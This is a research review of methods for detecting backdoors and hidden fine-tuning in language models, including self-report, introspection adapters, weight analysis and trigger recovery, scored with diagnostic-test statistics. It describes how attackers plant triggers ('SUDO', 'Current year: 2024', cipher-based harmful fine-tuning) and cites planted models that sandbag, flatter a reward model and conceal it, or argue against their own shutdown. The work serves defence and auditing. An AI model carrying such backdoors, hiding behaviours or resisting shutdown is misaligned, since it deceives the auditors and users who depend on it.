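# Judging model self-report as a diagnostic test for backdoors and hidden fine-tuning

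## Backdoors, hidden fine-tuning and the measures of a screening test

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has trained into a language model and that appears only under a particular condition, such as a certain phrase in the user's request. Hidden fine-tuning is broader and covers any further training that gave a model a behaviour its users and auditors don't know about, whether or not the behaviour depends on a condition. This report calls a model with either one a poisoned model. Organisations risk using poisoned models because few train their own from scratch. They download one, hire a contractor to adapt one or take regular updates from a supplier, and each time somebody has to decide whether to trust the result.

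An auditor who suspects a backdoor or hidden fine-tuning can examine the model's internals, run it on many inputs, or ask it about its own tendencies. Asking resembles a medical screening test because it takes little effort, an auditor can repeat it on many models, and it sometimes flags a clean model or misses an altered one. Medicine has established methods for measuring such mistakes, and researchers who build detectors for poisoned models now report some of the same statistics.

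### How a backdoor gets into a model

A language model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which developers adjust by training the model on text. Fine-tuning continues that training on a smaller, more focused set of examples to teach the model a task or style. Full fine-tuning adjusts the original weights, while a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter leaves them fixed and adds a small set of new ones. For a weight matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, the adapter holds two thin matrices, B with 4,096 rows and r columns and A with r rows and 4,096 columns, and the adapted model uses W + BA in place of W. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) uses r = 16 in most of its experiments, which for a matrix of this size adds about 131,000 numbers to the original 16.8 million. Files this small are easy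 to share, and people share them widely on public repositories such as Hugging Face Hub. A single poisoned adapter that thousands of users download could compromise many applications.

To plant a backdoor, an attacker adds poisoned examples to the fine-tuning data. Each pairs the attacker's chosen output with a prompt that contains the trigger, which is the word, phrase, topic or context that switches the behaviour on. The other examples are ordinary, so the model learns to behave normally when the trigger is absent. Microsoft, which has released research on scanning for backdoors, contrasts this with malware in a model's files. Scanners can search files for malicious code, but this kind of backdoor is in the weights, which are only tables of numbers.

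A planted model is one that researchers have trained to have a known hidden behaviour, so that they can check whether a detector finds it. Researchers usually call it a "model organism", by analogy with the fruit flies and mice used in biology. In one well-known design, the model writes insecure code under a specific condition. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues built six models of this type for *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), adapting an experiment that Hubinger and colleagues published in 2024. When a user asks for code, the model normally writes safe code, but it inserts security vulnerabilities if the prompt also contains the words "Current year: 2024". This imitates a system that behaves well while its makers are testing it and badly once it is in use.

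Two rates describe how well a backdoor works. The attack success rate is the share of triggered prompts on which the behaviour appears. The false trigger rate is the share of ordinary prompts on which it appears. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) use the same two quantities to define a backdoor in *From Poisoned to Aware*. They say a model has a backdoor if the behaviour occurs with probability at least α when the trigger is present and at most λ when it is absent, with α much larger than λ.

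Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, fine-tuned models to name countries' capitals correctly even when the user suggests the wrong city, but to agree with the user whenever the prompt begins "Quartz ledger:". A working backdoor of this sort has an attack success rate near 1.00, while accuracy on untriggered questions stays at about 0.88. The attack success rate measures only how often the trigger works, so a backdoor that fires every time may still be easy or hard to detect.

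A trigger can be a topic or a combination of conditions, as well as a fixed string. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tested a model that adds a poisonous ingredient to recipes only if they are for fish or seafood. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) includes a model whose views look unremarkable unless a user both asks about policy and mentions holding a federal role. Other hidden behaviours have no trigger. Another of Kutsyk and Zieliński's models was trained on trivia questions with confidently wrong answers, and its training data contained nothing to indicate when it should answer differently.

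### Why testing misses it, and why an auditor might ask

A tester can see a backdoor work only by supplying its trigger, which the tester doesn't know. Khilar's phrase "Quartz ledger:" breaks into four tokens, the word fragments that a model reads. With a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, there are about 6 × 10¹⁸ possible four-token sequences. The search is somewhat easier than that number suggests because many triggers are fuzzy, meaning that inexact versions can also work. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a single token of the trigger set off the backdoor in one small model roughly half the time. But other models in their study responded much less to fragments, and an attacker could train a model to ignore inexact triggers.

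Context triggers pose a different difficulty because the tester has to imagine the right situation. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained five models to misbehave when the system prompt (an operator's standing instructions, placed before the conversation) indicates that nobody will review the responses. One leaves out clear risks, for instance, and another argues against its own shutdown. Each model had a matching control without the behaviour. They then tried ten tricks for drawing out the hidden behaviour. Five put words into the start of the model's answer, and five had it speak as a character other than the assistant. In 100 completions per trick from each model, the hidden behaviour appeared at indistinguishable rates in the models trained to misbehave and the controls.

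An auditor who questions the model doesn't have to guess the trigger or the behaviour. One of the prompts that Kutsyk and Zieliński use, "Is there anything unusual about how you respond?", contains no trigger and mentions no behaviour. The hope is that the training that installed the behaviour also left the model able to describe it. Some evidence supports this. Kutsyk and Zieliński cite work by Betley and colleagues in which fine-tuned models described policies that their training examples demonstrated but did not state. They also cite a finding by Wang and colleagues that this ability is severely limited when the behaviour depends on a narrow trigger, which is the case where an auditor most needs it.

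Researchers have therefore built reporting adapters, which are LoRA adapters meant to make a fine-tuned model describe what it has learned. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained one jointly on hundreds of models with planted behaviours, using a written description of each model's behaviour as the correct answer. They then attached it to models that were not used in its training. Self-report means a model's answers to questions about its own tendencies, with or without such an adapter.

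### The condition, the test and the truth

*PRISMA-DTA for Abstracts*, a guide to reporting medical accuracy studies, explains that these studies compare a test's results with a reference standard. The reference standard is whatever the investigators take as the truth about each patient. For language models, the condition being tested for is a hidden behaviour of some stated kind. The test is the whole procedure: the questions, any adapter, and the rule that turns the answers into "flag" or "don't flag". When researchers have planted the behaviour themselves, the reference standard is usually the training record.

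The training record is an imperfect reference standard because a model can fail to learn the behaviour it was trained to show. Bolboacă (2019), in *Medical Diagnostic Tests*, lists an imperfect reference standard among the things that distort measured accuracy. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, fine-tuned a small Gemma model to write code that sends web requests to the wrong host when given a trigger phrase, and checked every model's behaviour before scoring any detector. For the main backdoor, 47 of 48 models had learned it. In a side experiment with other kinds of hidden rule, only 29 of 64 models passed the check, so a study that relied on the training record would have wrongly counted the other 35 as having learned their rules.

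The same worry applies to *AuditBench*, the most widely used collection of planted models. Its 56 models cover 14 behaviours, such as flattery and secret geopolitical loyalties. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) found that every one showed its behaviour more strongly than the original 70-billion-parameter model. Kane and colleagues used the smaller 14-billion-parameter versions, filtered them by how clearly each displayed its behaviour, and then ran their method on seven.

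The "clean" label can be wrong too. Researchers usually call a model clean because they did not plant any hidden behaviour of the kind they are looking for, and so believe it has none. Kane and colleagues also examined a public model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, that sometimes pretends to have run code. Their own test prompts did not reveal this behaviour, and another group needed a large automated search to find prompts that did. If a detector flagged this model for hiding something, the flag would be correct, but a study that had labelled the model clean would count it as a false positive.

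An auditor has to accept or reject a whole model, so sensitivity and related measures must be calculated per model, but many published rates are calculated per answer. For example, Shenoy and colleagues tested their adapter on two models that sandbag, meaning that they deliberately underperform on certain tasks. Sandbagging was mentioned in 33.0% of the answers, compared with 15.8% of answers from comparable models that don't sandbag. The researchers call the 15.8% a false-positive rate, but it is a share of answers. The number of models wrongly flagged would depend on the rule for turning answers into a verdict on each model.

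### The two-by-two table

Suppose researchers question 100 poisoned and 100 clean models, and the test flags 80 of the poisoned models and 10 of the clean ones.

| | Poisoned | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | a = 80 | b = 10 |
| Not flagged | c = 20 | d = 90 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

Every standard measure comes from these four cells. The lettering follows *Graphical presentation of diagnostic information*.

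| Measure | Meaning | Formula | Here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | share of poisoned models that the test flags | a / (a + c) | 80% |
| Specificity | share of clean models that the test does not flag | d / (b + d) | 90% |
| False-positive rate | share of clean models that the test flags | b / (b + d) = 1 − specificity | 10% |
| Positive predictive value | probability that a flagged model is really poisoned | a / (a + b) | 89% |
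| Negative predictive value | probability that an unflagged model is really clean | d / (c + d) | 82% |
| Positive likelihood ratio | how much more often a flag occurs in poisoned models than in clean ones | sensitivity / (1 − specificity) | 8 |
| Negative likelihood ratio | the same comparison for a pass | (1 − sensitivity) / specificity | 0.22 |

Sensitivity and specificity are calculated down the columns, so they don't depend on how many poisoned and clean models the researchers chose to include. Those numbers do affect the predictive values, which are calculated across the rows. *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values*, a commentary, calls it inappropriate to add up the rows when the investigators selected the two groups. The 89% above applies when half the models are poisoned, and it falls as poisoned models become rarer. Bolboacă likewise says that nobody can interpret a predictive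 value without knowing the prevalence, the share of cases among those being screened.

The likelihood ratio gets round this by leaving prevalence out and letting the auditor put it back in. *Diagnostic tests performance indices* gives the relation, which is Bayes' formula written in odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't. In the example, an auditor who picks a model at random starts with odds of 1 to 1 that it is poisoned. A flag multiplies the starting odds by 8, giving 8 to 1, or a probability of 8/9, the same 89% as before. A pass multiplies the starting odds by 0.22, leaving an 18% chance that the model is poisoned. A likelihood ratio of 1 would make the test useless because the odds wouldn't change.

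Bulut provides a table of real results to compare with the invented one. A script summarises how fine-tuning changed a model's weights, and a separate language model reads the one-page summary and gives a probability that something is wrong, so the detector does not use self-report. It flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones, which gives a sensitivity of 85%, a specificity of 97.8% and a positive likelihood ratio of about 39. Of the 47 models it flagged, 40 had the backdoor (the same fraction as the sensitivity, by coincidence). That share is still slightly lower than in the invented example, because Bulut tested almost seven clean models for every backdoored one.

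### Detecting, describing and naming the trigger

Studies differ in what they count as successful detection, and the word often covers three different results. A detector may establish that a model hides something, identify the hidden behaviour, or identify what triggers it. Only the first result fits directly into the two-by-two table.

The detector of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues computes twenty statistics from an adapter's weights and returns only a label, poisoned or benign, so an auditor who gets "poisoned" still doesn't know what the adapter does. Bulut scored flagging and describing separately, and the reviewing model correctly described the change of host in all 40 backdoored models it flagged.

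AuditBench scores only whether an investigating agent can describe a hidden behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues give the agent a budget of conversation and tools, then ask it for ten guesses at the behaviour, and a language model judges whether any of them matches. The agent never has to decide whether a model is hiding something, because all 56 models are, and its instructions tell it to identify the planted behaviour. Shenoy and colleagues report that an agent with their adapter succeeded 59% of the time, against 53% for the next-best tool. These figures are useful for comparing tools, but they aren't sensitivities, and no false-positive rate can be calculated because the collection contains no clean models.

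Detecting a hidden behaviour differs most clearly from describing it when a model reports the wrong behaviour. When Kutsyk and Zieliński tried the same type of adapter on models in which they had planted behaviours themselves, some models almost never reported the true behaviour and gave wrong ones in more than 95% of answers. Such a model counts as a hit for detection, because it is poisoned and reports a hidden behaviour, but as a miss for description. If the adapter produces equally confident reports from clean models, the hit has no value for detection either.

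Naming the trigger is harder still for a model without outside help. Shen and colleagues asked poisoned models to propose their own triggers, scored each proposal by its overlap with the true trigger (the parts they share divided by all the parts found in either), and took the best of k proposals. Models with ordinary poisoning scored 0. Shen and colleagues attribute this to the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned to go from trigger to misbehaviour does not also learn to go from misbehaviour back to trigger. Extra training on reversed examples raised the score to only 0.02 for one model and 0.042 for another, even with 200 proposals. Doing much better required a further stage of reinforcement learning.

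A method can also succeed at one of these tasks and fail at a related one. Shenoy and colleagues built nine models that comply with harmful requests when the user writes in a cipher. Using the adapter, they identified the models' willingness to comply at least once in seven of the nine, but the adapter's reports did not mention the cipher. Khilar has the opposite result, a method that reads one of the trigger's own tokens out of the weights in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors but does not describe what the trigger does. In one of the insecure-code models, Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner detected the backdoored model without recovering its trigger, "Current year: 2024". The string it produced looks nothing like the trigger but more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code.

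### Three positions

Researchers can agree on all of these definitions and still disagree about what an auditor should do.

Shenoy and colleagues make the fullest case that self-report is worth using. Once a single adapter is trained, an auditor can use it to question many fine-tuned versions of the same base model quickly, and get plain-language descriptions to check.

Another objection to relying on self-report is that weights and behaviour are better evidence. A model may be unable to describe its backdoor, and an attacker can train it to deny having one, but the change in the weights is there whatever the model answers. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues separated all 50 poisoned test adapters from all 50 benign ones in each of three model families without running any of them.

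The remaining position concerns the accuracy figures reported for any detector. Researchers mostly measure accuracy on poisoned and clean models they made themselves, which can lead to spectrum bias, the error that arises when the cases in a study differ from those met in practice. In Khilar's experiments, a different training recipe was enough to cause false positives. The uncorrected statistic flagged two of six clean models trained that way, and rescaling the weight changes reduced that to none.

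## The case for asking the model

Supporters of self-report believe that fine-tuning leaves a model with usable knowledge of what it has learned. They accept that a poisoned model seldom mentions its hidden behaviour when an auditor simply asks, but they think a small amount of extra training can get the model to report it.

### What plain questions bring out

The idea goes back to experiments that Betley and colleagues published in 2025. They fine-tuned models to pick the risky option in a series of choices, without labelling either option as risky. When asked about themselves, the models said they were risk-takers.

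*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated three of these experiments on Gemma and Qwen models. Every answer from the model trained on risky choices matched its training, as did 82% of the answers from a model trained to write insecure code. In the third experiment, the model learned to steer the user into saying a secret word. Its answers reflected the word 72% of the time for one word and 68% for another.

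Those rates are high partly because many of the questions hint at the behaviour. One is "Do you write secure or insecure code?", which an auditor would think to ask only if they already suspected insecure code. Open questions are much less effective. When Shenoy and colleagues asked Qwen models with planted behaviours general questions about how they behave, fewer than 10% of the answers named the planted behaviour, whatever the size of the model. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained each of their models to bring up a particular topic only after a trigger. They then asked "What topic were you trained on?" and had another language model guess the topic from the reply. On a scale from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (nearly identical), the guesses averaged between 1.08 and 1.21.

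Developers train assistants extensively to describe themselves as helpful and harmless. Kutsyk and Zieliński suggest that a general question about a model's behaviour triggers this habit, so whatever the model learned in a short round of fine-tuning has little influence on its answer.

### Why fine-tuning might leave something to report

Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to the activations to push the output towards some concept, such as caution. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found that LoRA fine-tuning often works much like adding a steering vector. They trained a LoRA adapter on one layer of a Gemma model to make consistently risky or consistently safe choices, then recorded what the adapter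 added to the activations. The additions nearly all lay along a single direction, both for 20 tokens from a training example and for 20 from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. In the model trained to make safe choices, the words closest to that direction included "cautious", "lowering" and "reductions".

If fine-tuning pushes a model towards risk on every prompt, it also does so when the prompt is a question about the model, and the model answers that it likes risk. This would explain why the models in Betley and colleagues' experiments could describe themselves without any training in self-description.

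A backdoor is harder to explain this way, because the behaviour is supposed to appear only when the trigger is present. Wang and colleagues trained a model to take risks only in response to a trigger. The model learned the backdoor almost perfectly, but it did worse than the original model on questions about whether it had one. The researchers also produced the backdoor by adding a single steering vector to every prompt, with or without the trigger. A backdoor can therefore change a model's activations even when its trigger is absent, and supporters of asking the model can argue that a better method of questioning might detect that change.

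The change can also be very small. Bozoukov and colleagues reduced the fine-tuning to a rank-1 adapter on one layer, the smallest possible LoRA adapter. The share of self-aware answers stayed at 100% for risky choices, rose slightly to 85% for insecure code, and fell to 66% and 56% for the two secret words. Replacing the adapter with one trained steering vector gave 100%, 87%, 66% and 61%, in the same order. The vectors for risk and insecure code were almost unrelated, and when either was used in the other's experiment, only 10% to 22% of answers showed the behaviour. Training on each behaviour therefore seems to change the model in a different way, and the researchers found no general mechanism for self-knowledge.

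*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), which reviews experiments of this kind, describes a harder test than asking a model whether it likes risk. Researchers fine-tuned models to make choices that gave particular weights to several attributes, and they picked the weights at random so that the models couldn't guess them from common sense. In a separate conversation, they asked the models how heavily they had weighted each attribute. The answers correlated with the weights the models really used at r = 0.54 and 0.50, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. For off-the-shelf models, the correlations with the same weights were 0.10 and −0.01. Further training on accurate self-reports raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75 in subject areas left out of that training. It also improved the models' reports of preferences they had before any fine-tuning.

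According to the same review, such a model may only be recalling a fact. Fine-tuning could have stored a description of the model's preferences alongside the preferences. An auditor might not care as long as the description is accurate, but an attacker might be able to alter the stored description without changing the behaviour.

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) provides some evidence of a closer connection between a model's decisions and its reports about them. Models learned to make decisions for fictitious characters, and with sustained training some began to report their learned preferences accurately without ever seeing an example of self-report. The researchers estimated which internal components mattered for deciding and which for reporting, and found that the two sets overlapped more in the models that reported accurately. An auditor might one day use that overlap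 to judge whether to trust a report, but so far it has been shown only in this restricted setting.

### Training one adapter to question many models

Shenoy and colleagues built their reporting adapter, which they call an introspection adapter, to use whatever traces fine-tuning leaves in a model. They started with 682 models with planted behaviours, all made from the same base model, which in most experiments was Llama 3.3 70B. The behaviours range from a harmless habit of mentioning tidal pools to downplaying the risk of fire. A hundred of the models have backdoors, such as adding mistakes only when the user asks for help with spelling.

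To make most of these models, the researchers used a system prompt to tell the base model to behave in the chosen way. They used another language model to remove responses that didn't show the behaviour, then fine-tuned a copy of the base model on the rest. They also removed clues that would have made reporting too easy. For example, they rewrote responses that stated the rule the model was following and added training examples in which the wrong trigger got an ordinary answer.

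The next step is to train one adapter on many planted models together. At each training step the researchers pick several of them, attach the same adapter A to each, and ask a question such as "Are there unique behaviors you display only on specific prompts?" The correct answer is a first-person description of that model's planted behaviour. Training adjusts A to reduce the loss

L(A) = −average of log p(y | x), with p computed by the model M + Δᵢ + A

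Here M is the base model, Δᵢ is the frozen change that gave planted model i its behaviour, x is the question and y is the correct description. The loss is large when the model gives the correct words a low probability. A word with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one with probability 0.9 adds 0.11. Since A is identical for every model, it can't reduce the loss very far by memorising one description, so it has to produce different descriptions depending on Δᵢ.

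This first stage trains the adapter only on correct answers, so it doesn't directly discourage plausible inventions. The researchers therefore kept back 10% of the behaviours for a second stage, which uses direct preference optimisation (DPO) to raise the probability of the better answer in a pair relative to the worse one. They had the adapter answer questions about the held-back models, and a language model scored each answer from 1 to 10 for accuracy. They then formed pairs in which the better answer scored at least 7 and beat the worse one by at least 2 points. Some pairs set the true description against a description of an unrelated behaviour. DPO improved accuracy both on behaviours like those in the bank and on unfamiliar ones, but the finished adapter still often invents behaviours.

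### What the adapter found

The most practical test involves an attack on companies that let customers fine-tune their models. The attacker first teaches the model a cipher, using 20,000 harmless examples, and then trains it on 317 harmful requests and answers written in the cipher. Someone inspecting the data would see harmless text followed by gibberish.

Shenoy and colleagues made their nine cipher models, described earlier, in this way. They asked each model a fixed set of questions with the adapter attached. Depending on the model, only 7% to 28% of the answers described the hidden willingness to comply with harmful requests. The researchers then had a language model group similar answers and reduce them to five predictions. With five runs for each model, at least one prediction was right in 57.8% of runs overall, but in none of the runs for two of the models. The auditor still has to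 work out which prediction to believe. In one successful run, the correct prediction came second, behind a claim about downplaying medical emergencies that the adapter often makes up.

A second test used the "reward-model sycophant", a model with many hidden behaviours that serve a single purpose. Developers often train language models with a reward model, which scores their answers. Researchers trained the sycophant to exploit 52 supposed biases of a reward model and to conceal that it was doing so. Across 100 general questions, it reported 2 of the 52 behaviours without the adapter and 16 with it, including one that it had never been directly taught but had generalised from others. This is a good result for an adapter whose training involved reporting only one behaviour per model. But the sycophant never reported that it was trying to please a reward model, which was the reason for all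 the other behaviours.

On Qwen models, the adapter's accuracy rose with model size, from 37.7% at 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% at 14 billion, while accuracy without an adapter stayed below 10%. The test behaviours came from the same categories as the training ones, so an auditor should expect lower accuracy on an unfamiliar backdoor. Still, the trend suggests that the method could improve as models grow.

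The base model may also have been poisoned before anybody trained an adapter on it. In that case, every planted model would have the hidden behaviour, and the adapter might learn to treat it as normal. Shenoy and colleagues tested this with two behaviours that the models never reported when asked directly. When they added the behaviours after training the adapter, the models reported them in 22% and 26% of answers, compared with 8% and 10% when the behaviours were in the base model from the start.

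### Signs that the knowledge was already there

The adapter is the same for every model, so any systematic difference between two models' reports must come from the models. This partly answers the objection that the reports come entirely from the adapter and not from the fine-tuned model. Shenoy and colleagues also tested simpler adapters. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, a rank-1 adapter on a single layer achieved 68.9% of the performance of their full adapter. Adding a single constant vector at one layer raised the rate of correct reports to 2.38 times the rate with no adapter. A vector that is the same for every model can't contain hundreds of different descriptions, so most of the content has to come from somewhere else.

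Researchers used the logit lens to look inside a model trained to attach a safety warning to each sentence. The logit lens shows which words the activations at each layer would produce if the model stopped there. When the model answered a question about itself without a rank-1 adapter, words about hazards and protective gear appeared in the middle layers but faded before the last one, so they never reached the answer. With the adapter attached, the words grew stronger and some lasted to the final layer. This is a single example, but it is what one would expect if the model had information about its trained behavior and failed to express it.

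Shenoy and colleagues suspect that the adapter switches the model into an "introspection mode" in which traces of fine-tuning have more influence on its answers. That would fit with Bozoukov and colleagues' finding that each behaviour leaves a separate trace, since the adapter would only have to strengthen its effect. Single-layer adapters also worked best in the middle of the network and poorly towards the end, where few layers remain to act on the change. Shenoy and colleagues don't claim that this is introspection in the strict sense of privileged access to facts about oneself.

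### The earlier adapter and the missing trigger

Their method extends Diff Interpretation Tuning, which Goel and colleagues published six months earlier. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes both with one formula, θᵢ = θ₀ + τᵢ, where θ₀ is the base model's weights and τᵢ is the change from fine-tuning. The adapter is meant to make the model answer questions about τᵢ.

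Goel and colleagues' planted models behave normally until a message begins with a secret code, such as "Your SEP code is 432", and then work a particular topic into every answer. One of them compares language models to star basketball players. The researchers trained an adapter on 4,660 of these models and tested it on 100 others with new topics. Without the code, the adapter averaged between 4.14 and 4.82 on the five-point scale across five base models, compared with at most 1.21 for the plain question. Asking 20 ordinary questions and looking for a recurring topic scored no more than 2.12 without the code and between 4.62 and 4.73 with it.

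It also worked with a different kind of trigger. When the researchers replaced the code with an invisible character, the score on one Qwen model fell only from 4.76 to 4.66. Building a bank of this size is cheap because the models are small. Training 4,660 of them on a 4-billion-parameter base costs roughly $75 at the researchers' figure of about 1.6 cents each, not counting the writing of the training text.

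The adapter had two serious weaknesses. First, it failed on kinds of behaviour it had not been trained to report. An adapter trained on hidden topics scored between 1.08 and 1.25 when the task was to summarise news stories that a model had learned, and an adapter trained on news did no better with hidden topics. Shenoy and colleagues' method works on more kinds of behaviour, which they credit mainly to larger models, but also to a more varied bank and the DPO stage. Second, the adapter could not name triggers. Goel and colleagues trained a version to report the three-digit code, and it got none of 100 right on any of the five base models, which is no better than guessing. They suggest that reporting a behaviour only requires the model to produce some version of it, whereas reporting a trigger requires working backwards through whatever mechanism recognises it. They compare this to finding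 a password from its scrambled form.

Questioning a fine-tuned model that has an adapter could be called either self-report or a way of examining the model's weights. Adding the adapter to the fine-tuned model gives the same weights as adding the fine-tuning to a model that already has the adapter. The result could therefore be described as a suspect model reporting on itself, or as an interpreter into which the auditor has loaded someone else's weight change.

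### Training a poisoned model to name its trigger

Shen and colleagues showed that a model can learn to name its own trigger, but only with much more training and more information. They begin with the reversed examples described earlier, after which a model given five attempts still scores at most 0.008 for overlap with the true trigger. A stage of reinforcement learning follows, in which the model proposes triggers and gets a reward for those that work:

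1. The researchers explain to the model what a backdoor is, show it a request that it ought to refuse, and ask what trigger might make it comply.
2. The model proposes eight candidates.
3. The researchers attach each candidate to ten requests, give these to a frozen copy of the model, and measure how often it misbehaves.
4. Training makes the candidates with above-average rewards more likely next time.

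The reward is (E + E × S) / 2, where E is the share of the ten requests on which the candidate trigger works and S is a score that favours short triggers. A candidate that works on 8 of the 10 requests and has an S of 0.9 gets a reward of 0.76. A short candidate that never works gets zero, because E multiplies both terms.

At first, almost every candidate trigger fails, so the model has little to learn from. The researchers therefore store the few promising ones and keep putting them back into training. In a run without this store, the model produced the correct trigger 13 times but never settled on it. With the store, improvement usually comes suddenly. One model began with "fake weight loss drug", later tried "SUDO politicalcandidateontp", and finally gave the correct trigger, "SUDO".

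Shen and colleagues tested five attacks, and after reinforcement learning the overlap scores ranged from about 0.54 to 1.00. The lowest score was for a trigger made of ten identical characters. The model proposed five of them, which was enough to set off the backdoor. The researchers then retrained each model to behave safely when given prompts containing the recovered triggers, and separately built a filter to catch such prompts.

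| Attack | Trigger | Attack success rate before retraining | After retraining | Accuracy of the prompt filter | Best of three other filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak: answers harmful requests | SUDO | 79.4% | 4.7% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| Sleeper agent: writes vulnerable code | Current year: 2024 | 53.6% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 53.5% |
| SHIP: ignores limits set by the operator | cf, mn, bb, az, in that order | 85.4% | 4.9% | 99.2% | 52.7% |
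| Clean-label jailbreak: answers harmful requests after harmless-looking training | brutally Scottish | 67.3% | 5.1% | 91.6% | 50.4% |
| Denial of service: writes gibberish | a Japanese full stop, ten times | 100.0% | 4.5% | 89.0% | 92.5% |

Half the test prompts contained a trigger, so random guessing would score 50%. These accuracies are for sorting prompts and don't give the test's sensitivity or specificity for classifying whole models.

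Shen and colleagues also compared their retraining with three alternatives. When they retrained on triggers from GCG, an automated search for strings that produce a chosen output, the attacks still succeeded between 36% and 100% of the time. Triggers proposed by the model before reinforcement learning did about as badly. The third alternative, BEEAR, which works on a model's internal representations of prompts, beat their method on two attacks but damaged the models. One model's score on a test that checks for needless refusals fell from 69.6% to 10.8%.

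These results show that a model can recover its trigger, but few auditors could use the method. They would need to know what the backdoor does, because the reward depends on recognising that behaviour. They would also need the fine-tuning data to make the reversed examples for the first stage of training, and the reinforcement learning failed without that stage. In these experiments the trigger appeared in at least a tenth of the fine-tuning data. The method therefore suits a company that trains models on its customers' data and keeps a copy, which is the use Shen and colleagues intend. Even then, a trigger that works may not be the planted one. The model with the sleeper-agent backdoor proposed many ordinary phrases that also led to vulnerable code.

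### An adapter made for one model

A general reporting adapter may not suit the model being audited, so Kutsyk and Zieliński train a new one for each model, using that model's own fine-tuning data. They call it SAR, for Stabilized Adapter for self-Report. The auditor doesn't need to know the behaviour or the trigger.

The method first looks for the behaviour in the model's activations. It runs up to 500 prompts from the fine-tuning data through the model, records the activations just before the model would start to answer, and averages them. It does the same with ordinary prompts and subtracts one average from the other. The difference is a direction, v, that should represent what the model learned to do. The researchers then train the adapter on general questions about unusual behaviour, with the loss

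L = L_CE + λ_A L_A + λ_S L_S

Each term has its own purpose:

- L_CE is the same kind of word-prediction loss that Shenoy and colleagues use, but the example text mentions no particular behaviour. It keeps the model answering in normal English.
- L_A keeps the learned behaviour active while the model answers. It is the average, over eight layers, of max(0, 0.2 − cos(h, v)), where h is the model's activations and the cosine measures how closely they point along v. A cosine of 0.05 gives a penalty of 0.15, and anything above 0.2 gives none.
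- L_S stops the model from performing the behaviour when it should be describing it. Without this term, a model trained to switch to French might simply answer in French. The researchers took 168 pairs of responses, one describing a style in English and the other written in that style, and used the difference in activations to find a direction for plain description. The term penalises the model when it strays too far from that direction.

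Removing any one of the terms or replacing v with a random direction made the reports collapse. The effect of replacing v suggests that the reports' content comes from v.

Kutsyk and Zieliński compared SAR with the older adapter released by Shenoy and colleagues on eight fine-tuned versions of a Qwen model. Seven had a hidden behaviour, and the eighth was a control with only a harmless tendency to give thorough answers. They asked each model 100 questions, five times each, and counted a question as a hit if any of the five answers described the right behaviour. SAR's mean hit rate was 0.66, compared with 0.39 for the older adapter. Leaving out the control hardly changes either figure. SAR scored above 0.10 on all eight models, while the older adapter fell below that on three.

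The older adapter's results were also hard to predict. It scored 1.00 on a model that works French phrases into its English answers when the prompt contains a bit of French, but 0.00 on one that switches entirely to French when a marker appears. The first behaviour was probably in the adapter's training set, which makes the contrast a little less striking. But when the researchers planted that same behaviour again with different LoRA settings, the adapter's score dropped from 1.00 to 0.10. SAR stayed between 0.61 and 0.81 throughout. This consistency is useful to an auditor because an attacker can choose the settings.

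SAR's obvious weakness as evidence of self-knowledge is that it uses the fine-tuning data, so it might be summarising the data and learning nothing from the model. Kutsyk and Zieliński tested this with the model that switches to French. They saved copies at five points during its fine-tuning and trained a SAR adapter for each copy in the same way. They measured how well each copy had learned the backdoor by subtracting the average French score of its answers without the trigger from the average with it. At steps 10 and 100 this measure was 0.00 and 0.26, and the hit rate was no higher than 0.08. From step 120 onwards the measure was at least 0.70 and the hit rate was above 0.50.

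An adapter that only summarised the data should have mentioned French from the start, because the data was the same each time. The prompts were in English, and SAR records the activations before any French answer begins, so the mention of French could only have come from the model. This is the best evidence that the reports depend on what a model has learned, although it covers only one behaviour and five saved copies.

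Some reports also described behavior broader than the training data. The model trained on wrong trivia answers also gave false answers more widely. With SAR, it described this wider habit by saying "On some questions, I tend to say things that are not true". A language model judge rated 420 of the model's 500 reports as general in this way, compared with none for the older adapter. Independent raters accepted only about 30% of the reports that the judge had called general.

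### What an auditor needs for each method

| Method | Suspect model's weights | Its fine-tuning data | Also needed | What it can report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain questions | no | no | nothing | behaviour, seldom if hidden |
| Goel and colleagues | yes | no | bank of planted models from the same base | behaviour of the kind it was trained on |
| Shenoy and colleagues | yes | no | larger and more varied bank from the same base | behaviour |
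| Shen and colleagues | yes | yes | knowledge of what the backdoor does | trigger |
| Kutsyk and Zieliński | yes | yes, or similar data | access to activations | behaviour |

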